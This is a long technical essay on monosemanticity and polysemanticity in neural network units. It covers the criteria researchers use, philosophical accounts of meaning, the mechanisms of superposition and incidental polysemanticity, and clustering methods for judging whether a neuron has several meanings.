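Most researchers who call a unit monosemantic do not start from a theory of content. They apply a test, and different groups apply different ones. Kola Ayonrinde and Raphaël Millière sort these out in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, which they presented in July 2026 at *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They find five criteria in use:

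1. The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
3. Its behaviour has a short description in natural language.
4. It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
5. Nobody can split it into smaller components.

The first criterion is popular because a computer can apply it. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that compares samples in pairs to measure whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble one another. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples, so the paper derives a way to compute exactly the same score in one pass through the data, which makes it fast enough to use in training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the second criterion, because it measures how distinctly a unit's activations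 differ from one concept to another.

A unit can pass some of the five criteria and fail others. The "John" neuron fails on coherent inputs, but there is a good case that it has a single causal role. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, so it may rarely miss a cat, but its inputs as a whole are incoherent. Conversely, suppose a latent fires on all French text and nothing else, but nothing later in the network depends on it. It easily passes the first three criteria but has no causal role.

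That last case is a realistic worry. A common way to label latents is to have a language model write a description and then check whether the description predicts when the latent will fire on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that passing this check shows only an association between the description and the inputs that activate the latent. It doesn't confirm what the latent does. They also cite a finding that such descriptions can score well on random structure. Probes have a similar weakness. A probe can read a concept off a direction with high accuracy even when pushing the activations along that direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

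### Why only two of them count

Ayonrinde and Millière think that much of the disagreement disappears once we notice that the criteria serve different purposes. Some provide evidence, which may be inconclusive, that a unit is monosemantic. Coherent inputs and reliable detection are presumably evidence of this kind, much as a fever is evidence of an infection without being one. Other criteria, most obviously a short description, are properties that people want a unit to have because they make it easier to understand. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Persian has the single word "taarof" for a code of ritual courtesy that takes a whole phrase to explain in English, so a unit that represents taarof would need a longer description in English without having more meanings.

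Ayonrinde and Millière consider the remaining two conditions constitutive, meaning that they make a unit monosemantic rather than just indicate that it is. First, the unit has to correspond to one variable that causally affects what the model computes. Second, breaking the unit into smaller parts must not yield a better explanation "at the chosen level of grain".

The second condition matters more, because the first excludes very little by itself. The activation of any neuron that affects the output is a causally relevant variable, so 4e:55 would pass. The variable has to come from a good explanation of what the network is doing, and we use the second condition to judge whether an explanation has divided things finely enough.

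It handles the clear cases well. Layers after neuron 4e:55 receive its activation along with those of hundreds of other neurons, so they can respond differently to the same activation depending on whether the other neurons suggest a cat or a car. If they do, separating the two meanings should improve an account of why the network labels a photograph "tabby cat." In the toy network of Bricken and colleagues, separating the neuron's two features, A and B, would improve nothing because later layers cannot distinguish them. The neuron therefore has the single meaning "A or B," even if the two look unrelated to us. We would want this result for a general unit, but a test of whether its inputs are coherent could never give it.

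### How fine is fine enough?

The phrase about grain is harder to accept as it stands, because whether a latent is monosemantic can depend on what is being explained. A latent that fires on dogs is monosemantic for someone explaining why an image classifier answers "animal" and not "vehicle", since dividing dogs into breeds adds nothing to that explanation. But a finer division may well help someone explain why the classifier answers "greyhound" and not "whippet", and then the same latent is not monosemantic.

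Williams and colleagues defend this sort of relativity. They reject what they call the "One True Decomposition", the assumption that a network has a unique natural set of parts. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple step in one explanation and as a mechanism made of ion channels in another, and neither level is the real one. In their view, it is a problem that the number of latents changes with the researcher's settings only if one assumes that a single correct set exists. They think researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support prediction, causal understanding and intervention, and the best one may depend on the purpose.

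That is reasonable advice about explanation, but as an account of meaning it allows too many meanings. An anthropologist studying inheritance may explain much more by separating maternal aunts from paternal ones, but the English word "aunt" still has one meaning. A researcher's curiosity about breeds is likewise the wrong kind of reason for giving a neuron a second meaning.

One modest fix is to divide a latent's meaning only when doing so better explains how the network uses the latent. If later layers treat greyhounds and whippets alike, our own interest in the difference doesn't make the latent polysemantic. The fix doesn't always settle how finely to divide meanings, since a network may use the broad category for one purpose and the breeds for another, but it rules out distinctions finer than those the network makes.

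It is easier to commit the opposite abuse, which is to choose the grain after seeing the results and make it coarse enough for almost any latent to pass. "Improve" also needs to include a penalty for complexity, because a finer description nearly always fits the data at least as well as a coarser one. Without that penalty, no unit would be monosemantic until every input had its own unit. A claim that some method yields monosemantic units therefore means little unless researchers state the behaviour to be explained and fix the grain in advance. Ayonrinde and Millière ask for better norms for reporting such claims.

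Even after we decide how finely to divide meanings, the evidence may not show whether a neuron has one meaning. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if topic and sentiment always change together in the available text, a method that learns from those changes will recover a mixture of the two, and nobody could tell from that text whether a unit stands for one or both. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that researchers usually evaluate representations of concepts one at a time, implicitly assuming that the concepts vary independently. A unit that appears to respond to only one concept in such an evaluation may also respond to a second that nobody varied.

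### Is "dog" a single meaning?

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that "a single meaning" is clear enough to be a goal. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he describes what he calls the monosemanticity assumption, which is roughly that every variable a network represents will have a single meaning in a good description of the network. It is easy to confuse this assumption with the ideas that networks represent variables as directions and that they store more directions than they have dimensions. Both of those ideas could be true even if many of the directions represented nothing a person would recognise.

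Smith's main example is "dog". It seems as simple as a concept can be, but one could equally call it a compound of all the breeds. Are "dog" and "greyhound" both simple, or is one simpler than the other? Should a network have a direction for each, or treat one as a variation on the other? He sees no reason to think that the world is already divided into simple concepts for a network to find.

This objection is strong against anyone who defines monosemanticity by the simplicity of a concept, but weaker against monosemanticity itself. A concept with subtypes is general, and being general doesn't give a word more than one meaning. "Dog" covers greyhounds and poodles just as "aunt" covers aunts on both sides of the family, so the breeds alone give no reason to call a dog neuron polysemantic. Smith also grants that some directions are plainly closer to having one meaning than some neurons are,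 and many researchers need only that to prefer those directions to those neurons.

A second example does more damage to current practice. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and the counter has a perfectly definite job although it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might have variables like that. Someone who judged units by the inputs that activate them would find such a variable unintelligible and might well label it polysemantic. By the two conditions of Ayonrinde and Millière it could be as monosemantic as anything in the network, which is a good argument for their preferring causal roles to coherent inputs. (Smith goes further and argues that what a unit means can depend on the circuit that is using it.)

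### Is "polysemantic" a misnomer?

Others have the opposite complaint, that researchers see many meanings where there is one broad one. If a language had separate words for a gate that people walk through and a gate that cars drive through, its speakers might think the English word "gate" mixes two meanings, yet English speakers have one idea that covers both. Researchers who find a neuron's inputs unrelated may likewise be missing a broad idea that covers them all. On this view, "polysemantic" is often the wrong word, and neurons represent broad basic ideas that the network combines into specific ones. For example, the network might represent the Golden Gate Bridge by combining the ideas of a suspension bridge, something orange and San Francisco.

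A blogger who browsed the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, reported hardly any with truly unrelated meanings. Many responded to varied examples of one abstract theme, such as the closing remarks of sales emails. The closest to a polysemantic neuron fired on erotic stories and cooking instructions, but the blogger saw a common theme of pleasure, with the word "cream" as a link.

However, most people could think of a theme that unites any two topics if they had a few minutes. Aristotle's test for words is a useful check because it requires a general meaning to exclude something. "Pleasure" would also cover massages, holidays and birdsong. If the neuron fires on those too, the theme deserves to be taken seriously, because we could have used it to predict the new cases. If the neuron fires only on sex and recipes, the theme is the observer's invention. The neuron might also respond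 to particular words, such as "cream", that happen to occur in both kinds of text.

The misnomer argument is plausible for some neurons but needs checking case by case. It looks hopeless for the neuron that Bricken and colleagues found, because any theme broad enough to cover academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text would cover most of what people write.

### Content that is indeterminate without being vague

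The four-way scheme for words leaves out a possibility that comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories in which the content of a representation depends on what it was selected for.

The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue when a small dark object flies past. Some state inside the frog connects the sight to the tongue. On this theory, that state doesn't represent airgun pellets, even though a pellet would trigger it, because catching pellets never helped any frog survive. But when the frog's ancestors succeeded, what they caught was a small dark moving object, a fly, and food. Each of these facts helps explain the success, so each is a candidate for what the state represents.

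Philosophers have tried to choose between these meanings. Karen Neander prefers the small dark object, because that is what the frog can detect, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has not malfunctioned. Ruth Millikan prefers something closer to food, because snapping helps the frog only if it catches food. Each principle also tends to support meanings its author didn't choose. Millikan's leads to "a fly that isn't poisonous" and even more specific meanings, while Neander's leads to the pattern of light on the frog's retina.

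Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, proposes that the frog's state has all the candidate contents, so we don't have to choose one. On this view, the disagreement persists because each side has correctly described one of these contents. The indeterminacy is limited, since pellets and distant helicopters remain excluded. A frog that could talk would still find it useful to hear a sentence whose meaning was indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark thing over there".

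Bergman at first defended this by comparing it with vagueness, a kind of indeterminacy that does little harm to language. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) concludes that the two are most likely different. The frog's candidate contents can be listed because each clearly meets the theory's conditions. No such list can be made for "tall", because it is itself vague which cut-offs are acceptable. It is unclear, for example, whether "at least 180.0 cm" or "at least 180.1 cm" belongs on the list. The later view seems right, and it affects the remedy. Reporting a height can help with a borderline case of "tall", but no measurement of the object would decide between "fly" and "small dark thing".

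The frog's state isn't ambiguous either. A speaker who says "bat" normally intends one of its meanings, but the frog's state doesn't mean "fly" on some occasions and "small dark thing" on others. And if the state had one general meaning, that meaning would settle whether snapping at a pellet was a mistake, but here the answer is yes if the state means "fly" and no if it means "small dark thing".

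A neuron might be like this if training counts as selection. Bergman notes that some versions of teleosemantics accept learning as a kind of selection, though others require biological or cultural evolution. A good candidate is the InceptionV1 neuron that looked like a detector for dogs' heads but responds mostly to fur. Suppose training shaped it that way because the texture usually came with a dog in the training photographs. Then "furry texture" and "dog" each describe part of why the neuron was useful. Its response to the photograph of a spoon was correct on the first reading and an error on the second. Dividing the neuron would not help, because its inputs don't fall into separate groups. It would be sensible to report both contents, since "furry texture" predicts when the neuron will fire and "dog" explains why its firing was useful.

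The frog detects dark specks in order to catch flies, so its candidate contents all lie along one chain. Cats and cars, the candidate contents of neuron 4e:55, do not lie along such a chain, because detecting a cat does not help InceptionV1 find a car. At most, each half of the neuron's response could be indeterminate in Bergman's sense, for example between a cat's face and the arrangement of eyes and whiskers that usually indicates one.

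## Why do networks use one neuron for several features?

Neuron 4e:55 came to respond to both cats and cars through training. Superposition would explain this as the result of having too few neurons for the network's features, but two features can also end up on one neuron by accident, even when other neurons are unused. The cause matters for what the neuron means, because some causes would combine features regardless of their content, while others depend on which features tend to occur together.

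### Three features on two neurons

In superposition, features share neurons in different proportions. Suppose there are three features and two neurons, and the features' directions are as far apart as possible, at 120° to one another. Elhage and colleagues found this triangle in networks they had trained. Each feature, when present at strength 1, contributes these activations:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
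|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −1/2 | 0.87 |
| Feature 3 | −1/2 | −0.87 |

(The 0.87 is √3/2, rounded. These neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative.)

The first neuron's value is −1/2 for both the second and the third feature, so someone who looks only at that neuron can't tell which of them is present. The second neuron's value is 0.87 for one and −0.87 for the other, so someone who looks at the whole layer can tell.

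To recover the features, we can measure how far the activation vector extends along each of the three directions and apply a ReLU to each result. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the vector is (1, 0) and the results are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, the exact strengths of the three features. This method works for any one of the features alone, at any strength.

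If features 1 and 2 are both present, their contributions add up to (1/2, 0.87), and the readings are:

- feature 1: 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 0.87 = 1/2
- feature 2: −1/2 × 1/2 + 0.87 × 0.87 = −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2
- feature 3: −1/2 × 1/2 − 0.87 × 0.87 = −1/4 − 3/4 = −1

After the ReLU, this gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The method finds the right features but halves their strengths. The readout is at fault, because no other combination of one or two features produces the vector (1/2, 0.87), so a better decoder could recover both strengths exactly. But when all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also what an empty input produces. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

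### Rare features are cheap to pack

The interference in this example follows a general rule. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length 1, then reading the activation vector $h$ along that direction gives

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is interference from the other features. A feature interferes only when it is present. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that rare features can therefore overlap with little interference, while a common feature would disturb the readings on many inputs.

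Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. The readout fails only when both are on and cancel out, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network reserves the dimension for one feature and treats the other as always absent, the error is $p$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. For features that are on 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

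Would training find such arrangements? Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze artificial features into fewer dimensions and then restore them with a ReLU. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Features also differed in importance, meaning how heavily the loss counted errors on them. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how sparse the features were:

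- When every feature was present on every input, the two most important features each got a dimension and the network dropped the other three.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs and dropped the least important.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, all five fitted in, arranged as a pentagon.

A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the intermediate stages for networks whose features are all equally important. It calls representation partial when features overlap but the network still drops some of them, and full when it drops none.

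The compressed layer in these experiments had no ReLU, so the network would work just as well if all the directions were rotated together, and it makes little sense to ask what a single neuron in that layer means. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU there. They trained networks with ten features and five neurons a thousand times at each level of sparsity and kept the best. When each feature was present on at least half of the inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. When features were present on roughly 20% to 50% of inputs, three neurons were monosemantic and the other two shared three features between them. At 8% and below, all five were polysemantic. Changing sparsity alone could therefore make all the neurons in the same small network monosemantic or all of them polysemantic, though Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

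### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain which features share by treating dimensions as a budget. The capacity of a feature is the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here the sum includes the feature itself, so a feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, which is the maximum because the total can't exceed the number of dimensions.

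When the loss is as low as possible, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't reduce it, so a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when the feature already had a dimension to itself, and it gets nothing if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less. Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra bit reduced the loss more than the last, the loss would be lowest when some features had whole dimensions and the rest had nothing.

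Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to add up the squares of many independent features with too few neurons. Whether returns diminish depends on the features' kurtosis $k$, which is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. (A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.) If $k$ is 3 or less, no features share. If it is higher, a feature shares when its importance $v$ lies in the range

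$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that depends on how scarce dimensions are. For example, a feature that is zero on 80% of inputs, and otherwise equally likely to be plus or minus some fixed amount, has a kurtosis of 5. The range then runs from half of $\lambda$ up to $\lambda$. If the feature is zero on 99% of inputs, the kurtosis is 100 and the range starts at about a fiftieth of $\lambda$.

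On this account, a polysemantic neuron combines features because they are rare and moderately useful, not because they have anything in common. But both the calculation and the basic experiments of Elhage and colleagues assume that features are independent. The features in those experiments were random numbers with no subject matter, so no two could be related. These models therefore assume that features sharing a neuron are unrelated, and are not evidence for it.

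### Accidents of initialisation

Polysemantic neurons can also form when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. A network's weights are random before training, so each feature is by chance connected slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. If training also penalises activations, which favours using few neurons, the penalty weakens every connection by the same amount, while the benefit of representing a feature strengthens each connection in proportion to its size. Weak connections therefore disappear as strong ones grow, until one neuron usually represents the whole feature.

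If the features for dogs and aeroplanes both happen to start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features have a 1 in $m$ chance of starting this way. In half of these cases, their connections have the same sign, so the features interfere and training separates them. In the other half, the signs are opposite and a ReLU at the output removes the interference, so both features can stay. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, so we should expect roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, and still predicts 4 when there are 4,096 neurons, sixteen times the number of features. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula.

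In this model, the shared neuron has an activation near 1 for one feature and near −1 for the other. It is polysemantic by the usual definition, but when only one feature is active, the sign of the activation shows which one. A neuron with its own ReLU could not work like this, because its activation is never negative. The training data also never contained two features at once, so sharing caused no interference. If dogs and aeroplanes sometimes appeared together, their contributions would cancel out, and the resulting error would push training towards separating them. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty, so the mechanism doesn't depend on one training method.

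Other proposed causes have less evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, mentions dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random. Dropout encourages a network to keep copies of a feature on several neurons, and those neurons may then carry parts of several features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) points to splitting words into pieces, since the same piece can occur in unrelated words.

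*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a related problem. The inputs that activate a supposedly polysemantic neuron may all contain the same word. A neuron that fires on "bat" in stories about caves and in reports on baseball might just respond to the word, in which case the neuron would have only one meaning even though the word has two.

### The same loss with purer neurons

If neurons can become polysemantic by accident, it should sometimes be possible to prevent this without making the network worse. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed this for a network of 1,024 neurons that had to recover 512 features from a scrambled 64-dimensional version. About eight features were active at a time. The researchers counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response, summed over all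 the features presented one at a time.

Networks trained at different learning rates (step sizes) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five more had two. The monosemantic neurons had negative constants, so they activated only when their input was strong. When Jermyn and colleagues started every neuron with a constant of about −1, training reliably found the more monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried.

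This shows that a network can reach a low loss without polysemantic neurons if it has more neurons than features. We can't conclude that real networks could do without them, because nobody knows how many features those networks have. The trick was also less reliable on a second task, computing absolute values, where it needed a high learning rate or less weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training).

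Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that fired for a large share of the features. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that these neurons mainly adjust how confident the network is in its output. By the usual definition, they are the most polysemantic neurons in the network. But each contributes to one job that has little to do with which feature is present, so "general" describes them better than "ambiguous".

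### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent. Fur and ears tend to occur in the same photograph, as do "December" and "Christmas" in the same article. Elhage and colleagues tried pairs of features that were always present or absent together. The network gave the two features perpendicular directions when it had enough room. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with even less, it kept only their sum. Features that were never present together went in opposite directions, where they could not interfere.

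Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the exercise with real text. Their features were the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in Wikipedia passages, so the researchers knew every feature and the words kept their natural correlations. They found that interference can be useful. When a passage contained "December", the overlap between its direction and that of "Christmas" helped the network restore "Christmas" as well. The network could hardly restore "Beatles" from the word "Beatles" alone, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the test passages that contained it. When only the surrounding words were present, a negative constant and the ReLU usually kept "Beatles" out of the output.

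Related words overlapped more when the network had fewer dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as sports and proper names. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay brought them back. That makes sense because giving every word its own full-length direction takes larger weights than letting related words share. In a smaller test with twelve features correlated in a circle, as the months are, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and those with twelve gave each feature its own dimension.

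However, useful overlap was not the main way of storing words. In one network with 800 dimensions, a decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words without a ReLU, but recovering another 4,073 required one to filter out interference.

"Correlated" may also be the wrong word for the features that get mixed. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that the latents of sparse autoencoders become polysemantic because of how often two features are present together, not because the features are correlated. Two independent features that are each present on 90% of inputs have no correlation, yet they occur together on 81% of inputs. Features can also be perfectly correlated but rarely present together, if they always occur together but only on one input in a thousand. The argument is about sparse autoencoders, and whether it also applies to neurons is an open question.

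### Homonyms and polysemes

These causes roughly match the linguists' distinction between unrelated and related meanings. If two features share a neuron because both are rare, or because of the random starting weights, the neuron resembles "bat", whose meanings share a form for reasons unrelated to their content. If two features lie side by side because they often occur together, the overlap could act as a common core, as in "newspaper". If the network keeps only the sum of two features, later layers can't recover how much each contributed. The result has a single, general meaning, like "aunt".

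The comparison with homonymy works best for incidental polysemanticity, where features are paired by chance. The pairs should therefore change if someone retrains the network from different random weights. Superposition is less arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues considered comparing networks in this way to detect polysemantic neurons, but their results suggested that correlations strongly influence which features share a neuron, so the same combinations might recur. Cats and cars may be a likely combination because few photographs show both up close. They would have to activate 4e:55 similarly and other neurons differently, as features 2 and 3 do in the triangle. They can't simply be opposites, because a ReLU neuron can't fire for both ends of one direction.

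The comparison with polysemy is weaker. The compressed layer of Prieto and colleagues has no ReLU, so their results are about directions and don't show which features would share a neuron. More importantly, occurring together differs from being related in meaning. Cars and roads appear in the same photographs but are very different things. Tabby and Persian cats are closely related, but a typical cat photograph shows only one of them. A network that packs together features that rarely co-occur could therefore put the two breeds on one neuron. A linguist would call the result polysemy or generality, even though it had the cause that is supposed to produce homonyms.

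Knowing why a neuron has several meanings isn't enough to work out how those meanings are related, and we can't infer the cause from a list of what the neuron fires on. The same list could result from superposition, an accident of initialisation, or perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the network that multiplies two numbers. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in trained networks.

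## Do the inputs that activate a neuron fall into separate groups?

A list of what a neuron fires on leaves out how it responds to things in between. Suppose we had five pictures that changed gradually from a cat's face to the front of a car. The four readings of a polysemantic neuron would each predict different activations. The series and the numbers here are invented for illustration:

| Reading | Cat | Mostly cat | Half and half | Mostly car | Car |
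|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| General | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vague | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Context-dependent, in a living room | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Context-dependent, on a road | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

An ambiguous neuron's response curve should have two peaks with a trough between them, because the middle pictures show neither a proper cat nor a proper car. A general neuron's curve should be a plateau, because the neuron's one broad meaning covers the whole series. A steady slope is a sign of vagueness, since any cut-off between responding and not responding would be arbitrary. If the neuron depends on context, the curve should change shape when the same five pictures appear in a different setting.

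### Other causes of the same curves

However, each curve can have another cause. "Pet" is a general word that covers dogs and goldfish, but people don't keep creatures halfway between the two as pets. A neuron with the single meaning "pet" would therefore have two peaks and a trough on that series.

A plateau can hide two meanings. Suppose a neuron adds up the evidence for cats and the evidence for cars, and the series fades one into the other at a constant rate. When the picture is a fraction $t$ of the way to the car, the activation is

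$$10(1 - t) + 10t = 10,$$

which is the same everywhere. The neuron looks general, although it is adding two separate features.

A slope does not by itself make a concept vague, either. A neuron might track an exact quantity, such as the number of people in a picture, or evidence for something that has a sharp boundary. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of the Pythia family of language models, suggests that a model has to piece together many small clues to detect French. It may therefore treat a yes-or-no fact as something more like a probability. The slope would then reflect how strong the clues are, even if "French" had no borderline cases.

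Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that fires on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. Its response to "return" changes with the setting, as we would expect if its meaning depended on context. But the neuron seems to detect the setting itself, and so to have one fixed meaning, "this is Go code".

Hardly any photographs show something halfway between a cat and a car, so photographs of cats and cars would form two groups whatever the neuron did. This makes it easy to mistake a gap in the data for a trough in the neuron's response. A researcher could make the missing pictures, but training never shaped the neuron's response to pictures like that, so a trough there could be an accident.

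### Cutlery, or dice and poetry

Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and check whether they fall into groups. Gurnee and colleagues describe a basic version for language models. A researcher takes the texts that strongly activate a neuron, records the vector that enters the neuron's layer for each one, and clusters the vectors, grouping similar ones together. One clear cluster is evidence that the neuron is monosemantic, and several suggest that it is polysemantic.

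But separate clusters can still share a meaning. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if its clusters do, such as a cutlery neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons. They reserve "polysemantic" for neurons whose clusters have no shared meaning, such as dice and poetry. They admit that this definition is subjective, because nobody has specified what counts as a shared meaning.

This admission matters because a neuron can be general rather than ambiguous even when its inputs fall into separate clusters. For example, a faceted neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons is most naturally described as general, with the one broad meaning "cutlery". Clustering may sort its inputs into three groups, but a person has to decide that all three are cutlery.

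People may well disagree about such decisions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples that other researchers found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron fires on lipstick and wild boars. Another fires on clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Someone who sorts the second neuron's inputs by appearance would count two groups, because clocks and combination locks both have round, numbered dials, while someone who sorts by use would count three.

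The observer may also lack the right concept. A commenter on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone studying a unit that activates more when a system gets warmer and when two separate pockets of gas mix. Entropy increases in both cases, but to someone without that concept, the unit looks polysemantic.

Counting a neuron's mistakes also doesn't show whether its inputs fall into separate groups. Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a property of the text, such as whether a verb is passive, from a single neuron. Some neurons had high recall (they caught nearly every case) but low precision (they also fired on much else). They note that such a neuron could be polysemantic or could represent something more general than the tested property. One neuron fired on all passive verbs, on the prepositions next to them, and on past participles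 in phrases like "the letter written by Ann". Those inputs look to me like one broad grammatical pattern without a common name, but the precision and recall would be the same if the inputs were unrelated.

### How many groups?

A clustering method also needs a way to decide how many groups there are. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, fix the number at five. Their method, PRISM, gives a unit several descriptions instead of one:

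1. It collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, spread evenly over that range.
2. A separate language model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups.
3. Another language model reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each group and writes a short description of what they have in common.

To test a description, a language model writes ten new texts that fit it. The score is the chance that one of these texts activates the unit more than a random text does, so a useless description scores about 0.5. Kopf and colleagues tried different numbers of groups on 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, with these average scores:

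| Number of groups | Best description of each neuron | All descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

PRISM scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives each neuron a single description, but PRISM's score is for the best of five descriptions. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, so luck could account for a good part of PRISM's margin over 0.5.

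The last column is more informative about meaning. The average falls with every increase in the number of groups. If most of these neurons had five separate meanings, we would expect five specific descriptions to do better on average than one description that blends them. Kopf and colleagues explain that coherent patterns are split across clusters, which suggests that five groups are too many for a typical neuron.

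To guard against this, PRISM measures how similar a unit's five descriptions are and counts the unit as monosemantic if they are much alike. Seven people wrote their own descriptions of the clusters for eight units, then rated how similar those descriptions were. Their ratings largely agreed with PRISM's scores, but they worked from the same five clusters, so the agreement supports the descriptions rather than the division into five clusters. The safeguard also wouldn't help with a cutlery neuron if the descriptions mentioned knives, forks and spoons but not cutlery.

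One of PRISM's main examples is a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier researchers had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns, each of which scored 0.98 or 0.99. These may be less separate than they look, since "a" also occurs in phrases like "a week" and "a few". The neuron could be responding to a word form, a possibility that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* raises for polysemantic neurons in general. The score for articles is odd in any case, because almost any English text contains "a" or "an", including the random texts. Either the new texts had unusually many articles or something else about them activated the neuron.

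The number of groups can also come from the data, but then it depends on the procedure. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft a broad explanation of a neuron that kept every plausible cue. They then split the explanation into single conditions and clustered those. In the layers they examined, neurons had between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings on average in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Llama's neurons may be more mixed, but the method clusters phrases about the inputs rather than the inputs themselves, so a wordier first draft could raise the count. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may also depend on the quality and variety of the text samples.

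### An index of polysemanticity

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) try to guard against groups that arise by chance. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each neuron in two late stages of ResNet-50. They turned the patches into vectors using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space, and then computed three scores.

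The first score measures how well separated the groups are. For each patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The patch's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

For example, a patch at an average distance of 0.2 from its own group and 0.8 from the nearest other group has a silhouette of 0.75. The method tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the highest average silhouette. The second score measures how closely the groups match the labels of the photographs, such as "school bus". The third measures how clearly each group matches one phrase from a long list, by comparing its best match with its second best.

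Gupta and Kumar compare each score with what randomised data would produce and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level. The index is the product of the three numbers, so a neuron at chance level on all of them gets 0.125. One neuron with a high index had patches that split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage. A neuron that fired on dogs' faces had small subgroups for different poses but got a lower index.

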